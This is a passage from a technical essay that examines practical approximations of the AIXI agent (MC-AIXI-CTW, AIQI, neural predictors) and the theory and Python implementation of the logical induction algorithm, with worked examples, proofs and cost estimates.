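Another line of work replaces the mixture over all programs with a neural network. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. This procedure generates short programs more often than long ones, so the training data favour simple patterns, as AIXI's weights do. In theory, a large enough, perfectly trained network would approach the ideal predictor as the limits on program length and running time were relaxed.

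One test used data from randomly generated context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. After training on other sequences from such trees, the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched its performance, so they had learned to do what MC-AIXI-CTW's predictor does by exact calculation. Larger networks did better in all the tests, and large Transformers trained on the output of random programs transferred some of what they had learned to other prediction tasks.

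The ideal predictor is incomputable, so nobody can directly check how close such a network comes to it. Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much damage a small remaining error can do. Suppose the ideal predictor gives a certain opening sequence a probability of one in a million. A network could treat each of the next 10,000 bits after this opening as a coin toss, and its average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits because sequences with this opening are rare. But in an environment that always starts this way, those 10,000 predictions would all be useless.

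Li and Teng show that the extra error in a particular environment can be as large as the average loss divided by that environment's weight, up to a constant factor. The weighted average of the extra error over all environments is only proportional to the loss. A network can therefore do very well on typical test data and still fail badly in rare environments. The result is purely theoretical, but it supports adding training data from important environments that would otherwise be rare.

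These networks only predict, so turning one into an AIXI-style agent would still require adding actions, rewards and a way to plan.

### Agents that don't search

Recent work on two universal agents, Self-AIXI and reflective AIXI, is theoretical so far. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour and uses this prediction instead of AIXI's exhaustive planning. MC-AIXI-CTW also learned to predict its own choices in the 2011 experiment, but Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead to choose its best action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends reflective AIXI, which can reason about environments that contain agents like itself. A program with unlimited time could approach reflective AIXI's behaviour, which may offer a way to approximate it.

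AIQI learns to predict the reward that follows each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that, under certain assumptions, the ideal version eventually acts almost optimally, the first such proof for an agent that has no model of its environment. The runnable version, AIQI-CTW, predicts with context trees. In the paper's tests, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with 8 runs for each.

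The settings gave MC-AIXI-CTW little chance to do well. It had only 5,000 cycles to learn in each environment, a limit chosen to keep the run time manageable, although Veness and colleagues had needed 25,000 for the grid and 5 million for Kuhn poker. In the grid it also used 40 simulations per decision instead of 500. In rock-paper-scissors, at least 95% of its actions were random throughout learning. The paper acknowledges that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach the best possible score with far more computation. The experiments therefore show that AIQI-CTW learns faster when computation is limited, but not that it would stay ahead if both had much more.

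### The scale of the tasks

The table lists the systems that people have run. The hardest task is the one with the most complex environment for which results exist.

| System | Replacement for the universal prior | Replacement for exhaustive planning | Hardest task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW (2011) | Mixture of context trees | Sampled futures (ρUCT) | Partially observable Pac-Man | Finds food and avoids ghosts, but doesn't use power pills well |
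| AIXIjs agents (2017) | 100 possible dispenser locations, or separate beliefs about each tile | Sampled futures (ρUCT) | Mazes with a hidden dispenser | AIXI's rule usually beats Thompson sampling, but stops exploring early |
| Φ-AIXI-CTW (2022) | Mixture of trees over selected logical statements | Sampled futures (ρUCT) | Epidemic among 1,133 people | Learns to end the epidemic, but wastes vaccine |
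| DynamicHedgeAIXI (2023) | Weighted models from a human operator | Reward estimates from each model | Epidemic control | Adapts quickly to better models |
| Networks trained on random programs (2024) | Neural network | None, as they only predict | Output of random programs | Larger networks predict better, and some skills transfer |
| AIQI-CTW (2026) | Context trees that predict future reward | None, as it takes the action with the highest predicted reward | 4 × 4 grid | Beats MC-AIXI-CTW on a small computing budget |

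Learning agents of other designs passed this scale long ago. Aslanides and colleagues noted in 2017 that agents based on deep neural networks had reached superhuman performance in Atari games and Go. Such an agent can learn an Atari game from screen images, while MC-AIXI-CTW played Pac-Man with hand-designed 16-bit observations. Li and Teng describe how a single language model can now translate, write, program and reason about mathematics without separate training for each task. Researchers tested AIXI approximations on the 4 × 4 grid in 2011 and were still using it in 2026.

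Part of the difference comes from computing power and data, since the experiments on AIXI approximations used single workstations or similarly little computing power. But the methods also scale differently. A context tree has to learn separately about each context it distinguishes, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Yang-Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still an open question whether anyone could build a good practical approximation of AIXI. For prediction alone, language models may come closest. Li and Teng treat the training of these models as approximating a Bayesian mixture over the sources of the training data, although the mixture's weights come from people's choice of data rather than from program length.

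## What does the behaviour of an approximation say about AIXI itself?

MC-AIXI-CTW uses simpler models and a shorter horizon than AIXI, only samples possible futures when planning, and takes some random actions. Any of these differences can produce a good or bad score, so a result counts for or against AIXI only once someone has ruled them out as the cause.

### Tracing a failure

The simplest case is a program that keeps predicting badly. Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture of models predicts well if at least one of its models is close enough to the true environment, so this program's mixture must contain no such model. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so we can't infer anything about AIXI from this kind of failure.

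A short planning horizon can also cause a failure that AIXI would avoid. In the maze experiments by Aslanides and colleagues, the programs looked 6 cycles ahead, and each cycle's reward counted 1% less than the previous cycle's. Those 6 cycles carry less than 6% of the total weight, and an agent would have to look about 300 cycles ahead to cover 95% of it. If such a program ignores a dispenser seven steps away, the failure comes from the planner.

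One way to isolate the planner is to give the agent the true environment, so that it has nothing to learn. In *AIXIjs*, such an agent never found the dispenser when it had very few simulations per decision. But controls don't explain every result. In another *AIXIjs* experiment, the agent using AIXI's rule collected much less reward than two agents that ignore reward and look for percepts they consider unlikely. Aslanides had no good hypothesis for why.

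In Pac-Man, the agent didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its context trees covered less than 4 cycles of history and it planned 4 cycles ahead, so it couldn't plan a longer chase. This behaviour may not have been a mistake. The rewards that Veness and colleagues list include none for eating a ghost, so an ideal agent might chase ghosts only to remove a threat.

### Tracing a success

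A program can do well because the programmer's choices, such as the binary code for rewards, happen to suit the task. Before the agent has any data, its context trees treat each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the 4 × 4 grid, one bit encodes the reward, so the agent expects 0.5 points from any action, about twice what the best strategy earns. In Tiger, seven bits encode rewards from −100 upwards. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected reward is −36.5.

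After the Tiger agent has listened a few times, losing 1 point each time, any model that treats the doors separately from listening still gives an expected reward of −36.5 for opening one. The agent therefore has little reason to try. In the grid, the same kind of model makes untried actions look attractive. The code therefore discourages exploration in Tiger and encourages it in the grid, although nobody chose it for that purpose. The random actions in the 2011 experiments gave the agent data on every action, which made these initial guesses less important.

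In the test problems, the agent could also recover from its mistakes, because the game restarted after it met the tiger or a ghost caught it. Veness and colleagues argue that their agent approaches the best long-run average reward in environments where no mistake is permanent, though they say the argument "isn't completely rigorous". AIXI is meant for all computable environments, including those where one wrong action does permanent damage. Success on the test problems is weak evidence of how AIXI would handle those environments.

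### Exploration in theory and in code

AIXI explores only as far as its prior makes exploring worthwhile, but MC-AIXI-CTW took random actions while learning in all nine environments. The settings that Veness and colleagues used imply that, over the experience they list for near-optimal play, 95% of actions were random in rock-paper-scissors, 88% in the cheese maze, 79% in tic-tac-toe, 33% in the grid, and fewer than 2% in the 1D maze and Kuhn poker.

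The random actions were added to make up for the program's short horizon, so their use isn't evidence that AIXI itself explores too little. The paper reports no learning runs without random actions, so its experiments don't show how much the agent needed them.

Aslanides and colleagues ran AIXI's rule without added random actions. Their agents still explored for a short time, because each tile they ruled out made the remaining tiles more likely to hold the dispenser. Some of this exploration was probably accidental, since a planner that uses few samples makes somewhat erratic choices.

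The evidence that AIXI itself explores too little comes from proofs. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in some computable environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* recounts a broader result about every agent that never acts randomly. For any margin below a quarter of the reward scale, there is an environment where such an agent never stays within that margin of the best possible value.

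That paper's own agent, AIQI, by definition takes random actions at a constant rate. The proof that it becomes almost optimal assumes that one of its models correctly predicts the rewards that follow from its behaviour. MC-AIXI-CTW's random actions become rarer quickly enough that their expected total is finite. In the grid, that total is 9,000 however long the agent runs.

More exploration is risky if mistakes can be permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes tests in 10 × 10 mazes with traps. Three agents designed to explore enough for long-run optimality explored until they fell into the traps. A fourth, Mentee, avoided them by leaving exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were. According to Aslanides, traps like these are central to many of the negative results about general agents.

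Long-run optimality may therefore be the wrong goal. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap can meet the standard by doing as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

### A dogmatic prior with numbers

A bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one pays 0.2 points every time, and the agent considers two hypotheses about the right one:

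- **Safe:** the right button pays 1 point every time.
- **Trap:** once the agent presses the right button, it gets 0 points forever, whatever it does.

The agent gives "trap" a weight of 0.9 and "safe" a weight of 0.1, but "safe" is true. It expects 0.2 points per cycle if it presses only the left button and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it switches to the right one, so it presses the left button. Both hypotheses predict the resulting 0.2 points with certainty, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. After a million cycles, the agent has earned 200,000 points instead of a million.

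The general theorem comes from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy and any small number ε, they construct a prior over all computable environments that makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as it expects an average future reward above ε from it. The construction has three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture. Build a "trap" version that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, and pays 0 forever once it deviates.
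2. Give the trap version a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the trap version has about 99% of the total.
3. While the agent follows the policy, both versions predict the same percepts, so these shares never change. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, which is less than the policy's value.

The policy can be very poor. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will also get a third right, while guessing at random would get half.

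One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines behind their bad priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposed test requires that a candidate machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with only a few extra bits. With ε = 0.01, the rigged machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. The ordinary machine needs more to run the rigged machine's programs, because it needs a description of the policy. But the test requires choosing an ordinary machine first, which raises the same problem.

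The problem also affects Bayesian agents with fewer models. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a version that contains a trap and giving that version far more weight. In an online demonstration, an agent starts 99% sure that the neighbouring squares are traps. It never moves, so it never learns that they are safe.

The demonstration doesn't show that an experiment could have discovered this, because it came after the theorem and used a prior chosen to show the effect. Someone running the two-button agent could inspect its weights and notice that both hypotheses will always agree about the left button, but by noticing this they would already have the proof.

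MC-AIXI-CTW would also have hidden the fault, even with the same prior as the ideal agent. One random press of the right button refutes "trap", and the agent then presses that button every time. A very short horizon can have the same effect. If the trap gave 1 point for the first press and 0 afterwards, an agent looking one cycle ahead would press the right button at once and find out that it is safe, while an agent with the same prior that cares about the distant future would keep pressing the left one.

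### Optimality that every agent has

AIXI was known to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property if the environments include all computable ones. For example, even an agent that always presses the same button is Pareto optimal. Any rival that does better in some environment must at some point act differently. Some computable environment leads up to that point and then gives the button-presser a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever, so the rival does worse there.

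Legg–Hutter intelligence is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which is true only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

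Whatever its universal prior, AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, but it may never learn what rewards it would have received by acting differently.

No tournament or benchmark could have shown that Pareto optimality is trivial, because the claim covers every possible agent and every computable environment. The proof only had to construct one environment for each pair of agents.

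### How incomputable AIXI is

Problems can be sorted into levels by how hard they are to compute. Ordinary programs can solve those at level 1. Level 2 contains the limit computable problems, which a program could solve if it could also look up whether any given ordinary program halts. A level-3 program could look up the same for level-2 programs, and so on. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that level 2 is the highest level whose solutions an ordinary machine can approach.

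The table shows the levels that Leike and Hutter prove to be sufficient in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

| Agent | Finding a best action | Coming within a margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

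For some reference machines, they also prove that level 2 isn't enough for the original infinite-horizon agent, even when a margin is allowed. More computing power would therefore not bring programs steadily closer to that agent. More simulations do bring MC-AIXI-CTW closer to a different target, the best plan for its own context trees and horizon.

The revised definition also fixes a mistake in the original, which counts only futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action. Running MC-AIXI-CTW could never have revealed this mistake. Its context trees always predict another percept, so its programmers avoided the problem without needing to notice it.

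Leike and Hutter also prove that no version of AIXI is computable:

1. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. A computable environment could run that program and pay 0 for as long as the agent does what the program predicts. Once the agent does anything else, the environment pays 1 forever.
2. AIXI would follow the program's predictions and earn nothing, so it would come to expect almost nothing from continuing.
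3. It would still give some weight to the true environment, where deviating pays 1 forever. At some point deviating would look better.
4. AIXI would then deviate from the program that supposedly computes its actions, which is a contradiction.

The same construction works against MC-AIXI-CTW if its sequence of random numbers is fixed. There is a computable environment where that program never earns any reward, while AIXI eventually acts differently from the program and earns the maximum reward from then on. However well an approximation performs in tests, there is an environment where AIXI would do far better.

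### Do the approximations vindicate the theory?

Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to principles such as minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. These principles define how an agent with unlimited computation should behave, and they can guide the design of practical programs. They present MC-AIXI-CTW as the first demonstration that AIXI can guide design in this way. The program follows the AIXI equation closely. It mixes all its models instead of choosing one, favours simple models, and updates its beliefs within each simulated future. Veness and colleagues also used the theory to help describe the environments where the agent should do well.

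They go further and write that AIXI will "proceed to act optimally to achieve its goal". Their experiments can't support this claim for all computable environments, and Orseau had published a proof against it the year before.

A sceptic could say that the program takes little from AIXI beyond its name. Both of its main methods already existed, and an agent called BLHT, published in 1997, had combined suffix trees with planning three years before Hutter introduced AIXI. In six of the eight smaller environments, a much simpler planner did about as well as the tree search.

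Veness and colleagues point out that BLHT used only the most probable tree and gave all trees equal weight at the start. Mixing the trees allows a much stronger proof that predictions converge. This is a good reply because the mixture and the preference for simplicity are the parts of the approximation that correspond most directly to AIXI. But the reply supports AIXI only as a source of design ideas, and an ideal with serious faults can still lead to useful ones.

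An approximation can also have a fault because it copies AIXI's design faithfully. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes AIXI's environment as a separate machine that receives actions on one tape and returns percepts on another. AIXI is therefore modelled as outside its environment. The same is true of any program built to the same interface, so the program cannot represent the environment changing its code or switching it off.

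Closer approximations would provide better evidence. In very small environments, a computer can search through programs by brute force. Veness and colleagues mention a 2006 study that compared AIXI with another universal learner in repeated two-player games with two actions each, and found that the two behaved differently. But Genewein and colleagues note that the computation brute-force methods need grows very rapidly as they steadily improve.

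A more practical test would remove the ideas MC-AIXI-CTW takes from AIXI, one at a time. One version could use only the most probable tree, and another could stop updating its beliefs within imagined futures. The 2011 experiments included neither version. If both scored as well as the full agent, the ideas taken from AIXI would be contributing little to its scores.

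## How does the logical induction algorithm run, step by step?

A programmer can implement the logical induction algorithm without the substitutions that AIXI requires. Alex Flint wrote a Python version to accompany a guide for software engineers. According to *Logical induction in Python*, its page on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, the program favors simplicity over efficiency. The download is about 15 kilobytes. The algorithm is fairly easy to write down, but it takes a long time to run.

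### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Garrabrant and colleagues contrast an uncalculated digit of π with a coin toss that someone didn't see. A person can work out the digit by thinking but needs a new observation to learn how the coin landed, and Bayes' theorem deals only with observations. Some philosophers proposed that a reasoner has to respect a logical connection only once someone has proved it. This leaves open what probabilities to use before the proof, when people may already suspect the connection.

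A well-known argument for the laws of probability is that anyone whose probabilities break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together lose them money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time. A bookmaker who has worked out the result of a calculation can always win money from someone who hasn't, and it seems wrong to call that person irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookmaker but limit how much the bookmaker can calculate.

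### The logical induction criterion

The definition has four ingredients:

- **A deductive process** is a program that lists, on each day *n*, the finitely many sentences proved so far. It could list all theorems of PA with proofs of at most *n* characters.
- **A market** is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar each day. Traders can buy or sell shares at that price, and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true.
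- **A trader** produces a trading strategy for each day, which states how many shares of each sentence to buy as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. A negative number means a sale. The trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- **A plausible world** on day *n* is a way of marking every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or", "not" and "if", and makes everything proved by day *n* true.

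Write T<sub>i</sub> for the trades that trader T makes on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives, and W(…) for what they are worth in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day *n* }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it.

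The table follows an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, with the purchases spread over two days. PA can prove "A or B" but can't prove either sentence alone.

| Day | What happens | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trader buys 10 shares of A at $0.20 | −$2 | +$8 |
| 2 | The trader buys 10 shares of B at $0.30 | −$5 | +$15 |
| 3 | The deductive process proves "A or B" | +$5 | +$15 |

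On day 3, the world where A and B are both false stops being plausible. At least one set of shares is therefore worth $10, and the trader has paid only $5. The trader is now ahead in every plausible world, even though nobody will ever prove either sentence on its own. If the market kept offering these prices and the trader kept buying, the trader's worst-case net worth would rise without limit after day 3, so it would exploit the market.

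The definition uses a weak notion of "plausible" because a program can check whether a finite set of true-or-false marks respects the logical connectives. Consistency with all of arithmetic would be a stronger test, but no program can decide it.

The profit doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the price of a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute approaches 0. A trader could spend 50 cents when the price reaches 1 cent, 25 cents when it reaches a tenth of a cent, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would collect 50 shares, then 250 more, then 1,250 more. Its possible profit has no limit, so it exploits the market even if the shares never pay out. In a logical inductor, the price of such a sentence therefore can't approach 0.

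Similar arguments show why a market that nobody can exploit gives sensible estimates. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so prices must settle. Or suppose an efficient program lists theorems whose proofs take very long to find. A trader could buy one whenever its price was below 90 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat. The market must therefore eventually price these theorems near $1 on the day they are listed, long before their proofs are found.

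Limiting the traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit would give a faster inductor that learns fewer patterns.

### What happens on one day

The algorithm sets each day's prices by predicting what the traders will do. It goes through four steps:

1. Add one new trader to those already in the market, and collect every trader's strategy for the day.
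2. Make several copies of each trader, each with a different limit on its losses.
3. Add all the copies' trades together, with less weight on later traders and on larger loss limits.
4. Search for prices at which this combined trader could gain almost nothing.

In Flint's code, a user calls `update` once per day with a newly observed sentence and a new trader. The function returns a list of sentences with their prices. It prices only the sentences that the traders' strategies mention, because no other price could affect their trades.

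### Traders as formulas

Prices depend on what the traders will do, which in turn depends on the prices. The algorithm deals with this circularity by having each trader submit a formula instead of an order, so the program can calculate what the trader would buy at any candidate prices.

Traders can build their formulas from constants and the prices of sentences on particular days, using four operations: addition, multiplication, maximum and a reciprocal. The reciprocal is defined as 1/max(1, *x*), so it never divides by zero. Other functions are combinations of these. For example, the smaller of *a* and *b* is −max(−*a*, −*b*).

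Flint's main example is a trader that values the sentence "Socrates is a man" at 80 cents:

shares to buy = min(1, max(−1, 8 − 10 × price))

The trader buys one share if the price is 70 cents or less and sells one if it is 90 cents or more. Between those prices, the amount changes gradually, and at exactly 80 cents the trader does nothing.

### The search for prices

For each candidate list of prices, the program calculates the trades and then what they would be worth under every combination of true and false. It accepts the first list where the largest possible gain is within a set tolerance. Flint runs this search on the Socrates trader alone, with a tolerance of 1 cent. The table shows what the program would calculate for some candidates.

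| Price | Trade | Gain if true | Gain if false | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 1 | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 1/2 | buys 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 3/4 | buys 0.5 | $0.13 | −$0.38 | $0.13 |
| 4/5 | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5/6 | sells 0.33 | −$0.06 | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| 1 | sells 1 | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The program returns 4/5. Any price between about 0.795 and 0.801 would have passed, and 4/5 is the fraction in that range with the smallest denominator. The result comes entirely from the trader's formula, since the program had no information about Socrates.

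With many traders and sentences, it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they do by considering a rule for adjusting prices. For each sentence, take the current price, add the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the current prices, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Suppose some list of prices stays the same under this rule. Then one of three things holds for each sentence:

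- The trader doesn't trade in it.
- The trader buys it, and the price is already $1. A share never pays more than that, so the trader can't gain.
- The trader sells it, and the price is already $0. The trader receives nothing for the share, so again it can't gain.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. Under the theorem, any continuous function from a solid cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. The possible prices of three sentences form an ordinary cube, and those of *s* sentences form an *s*-dimensional one. The adjustment rule is continuous because all six operations are.

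The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prices, and applying the rule repeatedly may not work. For the Socrates trader, a price of 0.5 becomes 1, then keeps alternating between 0 and 1. The algorithm instead tries lists of fractions one by one. The largest possible gain changes continuously with the prices, so it is tiny for all lists close enough to the ideal one. Some of these lists consist of fractions, so the search always ends.

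### Why trades can't jump

Without continuity, the search might never end. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence stating that its own price is below 50 cents. A share pays $1 if the price is below 50 cents, since the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. A trader would like to buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price.

The trader buys at 49 cents, where it may gain 51 cents, and sells at 50 cents, where it may gain 50. Its largest possible gain is at least 50 cents at every price, so no price would meet a tolerance of 25 cents, and the program would try fractions forever.

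A continuous trader must switch gradually from buying to selling, say between 49 and 51 cents. It makes no trade at 50 cents, so that price passes. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as limiting traders' precision, since a small enough change in price makes almost no difference to what they do. They also prove that a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences, one per day, approach 50 cents.

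### How the tolerance limits total gains

On day *n*, the tolerance is 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, which is 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, and so on. These amounts add up to less than $1 however long the market runs. The combined trader can therefore never be more than $1 ahead in any world, so it doesn't exploit the market. Starting with a tolerance of $1 would raise the total to $2 and work just as well, because any finite total is enough.

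### Why each trader needs a budget

Limiting the combined trader's gains doesn't by itself limit each trader's gains. If a clever trader gains $1 a day and a foolish one loses $1 a day, their combined gain is always zero, and the clever trader exploits the market without the search detecting it. The algorithm prevents this by capping each trader's losses.

Suppose a copy of a trader has a budget of $1 and wants to buy 5 shares at 40 cents on its first day. It could lose $2, so the algorithm halves the order to 2.5 shares. In general, the algorithm compares the trade's possible loss in each plausible world with the money the copy would have there, and scales down the order until the copy could cover the loss in all of them. Once the original trader's worst-case loss has reached the budget, the copy stops trading from the next day on.

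Nobody knows in advance how much a good trader needs to risk, so the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The first trader's copies have weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and the second trader's copies have half those weights. There are infinitely many budgets, but only finitely many need separate calculations on any one day, because a large enough budget doesn't restrict the trader.

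If an efficient trader could exploit the market, its losses would never exceed some fixed amount. A copy of it with a large enough budget would then make the same trades and gain without limit. The other copies could not cancel these gains, because their weighted losses never exceed $2 in total. The combined trader would therefore gain more than $1, which the price search rules out.

The same numbers also limit how much a single trader can gain. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so a copy's weighted gain is less than $3. For the first trader with a budget of $1, the weight is 1/4, so the limit is $3 ÷ 1/4 = $12. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304, and for the hundredth with a budget of $1, it is about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> dollars. All these limits are finite, as the criterion requires, but the later ones barely restrict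 prices in any run a person could watch.

### Where observations come in

The price search covers every combination of true and false, including those that the observed sentences rule out. Only the budget step uses the observed sentences to determine which combinations are plausible.

Observations therefore affect prices indirectly. Once the program has observed a sentence, a trader that buys it for less than $1 can't lose money on it, so the budgets never restrict that purchase. Traders that keep selling the sentence below $1 lose money in every plausible world. Their copies drop out one after another, and the price rises because the buyers remain. This takes time, and it only happens if some trader buys the sentence.

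A three-update run of Flint's program shows that the first prices can reflect little. The sentences are "Socrates is a man", "Socrates is mortal" and the implication "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal". The program observes the implication first. Each update also adds a trader like the one above, except that it trades in the implication and has a threshold of 50 cents.

| Update | Newly observed sentence | Price of "Socrates is a man" | Price of the implication |
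|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The implication | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "Socrates is mortal" | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Socrates is a man" | 0 | 1 |

After the first update, the program assigns a price of 0 to the implication it has just observed. After the third, it assigns the same price to "Socrates is a man", which it has also just observed. It never assigns a price to "Socrates is mortal", although the other two sentences together prove it.

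On day 1, the program prices the implication at 0. There is only one trader that day, and the weights of its copies add up to one half. It trades at most one share, so the combined trader can gain at most 50 cents at any price. The tolerance is also 50 cents, so every price passes, and the program presumably reports 0 because it tries 0 first. "Socrates is a man" stays at 0 because none of the three traders buys it.

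Two details of the printout don't fit the algorithm as Garrabrant and colleagues define it. At a price of 1, the traders should sell the implication. Their combined weight on day 2 is 3/4, so they could gain 75 cents if it were false, which exceeds the 25-cent tolerance. A price of 0.5, where they don't trade, would meet the tolerance. The program also prices "Socrates is a man", which doesn't appear in any of the three traders. Either the printed run used different traders from those in the listing, or the code departs from the published algorithm.

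In the example on PyPI, the program prices "the sky is blue" at 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at 0 after one update. These prices contradict each other, because the second sentence is true whenever the first is, so its probability can't be lower. Anyone could sell a share of the first for $1, buy a share of the second for $0, and make at least $1 whatever the colour of the sky. The second update swaps the two prices, which removes the contradiction.

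These prices are consistent with the logical induction criterion, because no finite set of prices can violate it. But they show that a price from the first few days should not be treated as a well-founded probability.

### What the algorithm costs

Flint describes the algorithm as at least triply exponential in the number of sentences, because three parts of the calculation each grow exponentially:

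- **Price lists.** Each additional sentence multiplies the number of lists to try. The tolerance also halves every day, so the program needs finer and finer prices.
- **Combinations of true and false.** For each price list, the program checks 2<sup>s</sup> combinations for *s* sentences.
- **Budget formulas.** The amount by which a budget scales down an order depends on the day's prices, so it has to be a formula too. This formula includes a copy of the trader's original formula for each plausible combination, which again means up to 2<sup>s</sup> copies.

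Suppose that on day *n* the program tries prices in steps of 2<sup>−n</sup>. Each sentence then has 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 possible prices, so there are (2<sup>n</sup> + 1)<sup>s</sup> possible lists of prices for *s* sentences.

| Sentences | Price lists on day 3 | Price lists on day 10 | Combinations of true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,025 | 2 |
| 2 | 81 | 1.1 million | 4 |
| 3 | 729 | 1.1 billion | 8 |
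| 5 | 59,049 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 32 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1,024 |

With three sentences on day 10, the three factors multiply to about 69 billion evaluations of a trader's formula. A computer doing a billion evaluations per second would need just over a minute for three sentences, about three days for four, and about 37 years for five.

These figures are for a search of the whole list, but the program often stops much sooner. In the Socrates example, it would need only 11 attempts if it tried fractions in order of their denominators. However, a trader whose orders change very steeply with the price may require finer steps than those used in the table.

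The three factors here multiply to give roughly 2<sup>(n + 2)s</sup>, which for any given day is an ordinary exponential in the number of sentences. "Triply exponential" usually describes a function that grows much faster, like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2<sup>s</sup>. The distinction makes little practical difference, since the program is already unusable with five sentences. But it does mean that most of the computation goes into the price search, so a better way to find prices would remove the largest factor.

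### Choosing the traders by hand

The calculation above leaves out the computation needed to run the traders. The guarantee covers every efficient trader, so the algorithm needs a list that includes them all. Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, the algorithm runs the program on the day number for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day.

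Most programs on such a list do nothing useful. If the list ordered programs by length, a 100-bit program would come after roughly 10<sup>30</sup> others. Only one trader enters per day, so that program would start trading about 10<sup>30</sup> days into the run. Flint judged that a real enumeration would make any test impractical, so the code lets the user supply the next trader at each update. In his own tests, he put the most interesting traders first.

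The proof works for any list that includes every efficient trader at least once, in any order. A list that starts with three hand-picked efficient traders and continues with the full list therefore still produces a logical inductor. If the code is correct, a run with only those three traders shows exactly what that inductor would do on its first three days.

But the choice of traders then determines almost everything the run shows. With the Socrates trader, the price is 4/5 because the user chose a threshold of 0.8. A user who wanted the program to price "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at least as high as "the sky is blue" could add a trader that buys the first and sells the second whenever the first is priced lower. The program's prices would soon follow that rule, but only because the user already knew it. In the theory, the list of traders already includes such a trader, so nobody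 has to add it.

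## What have attempts to make logical induction usable shown?

No finite run can show that a program fails the logical induction criterion, because changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose some trader exploits the changed market. A second trader can store the changed prices and use them wherever the first trader's formula refers to one of those days. After the last changed day, the two make the same trades at the same prices, so their total gains differ only by a fixed amount. The second trader would then exploit the original market, but no trader can exploit a logical inductor.

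A finite run can't confirm the criterion either, because a market with sensible prices for a billion days could start losing money to some trader the day after.

### What a run can test

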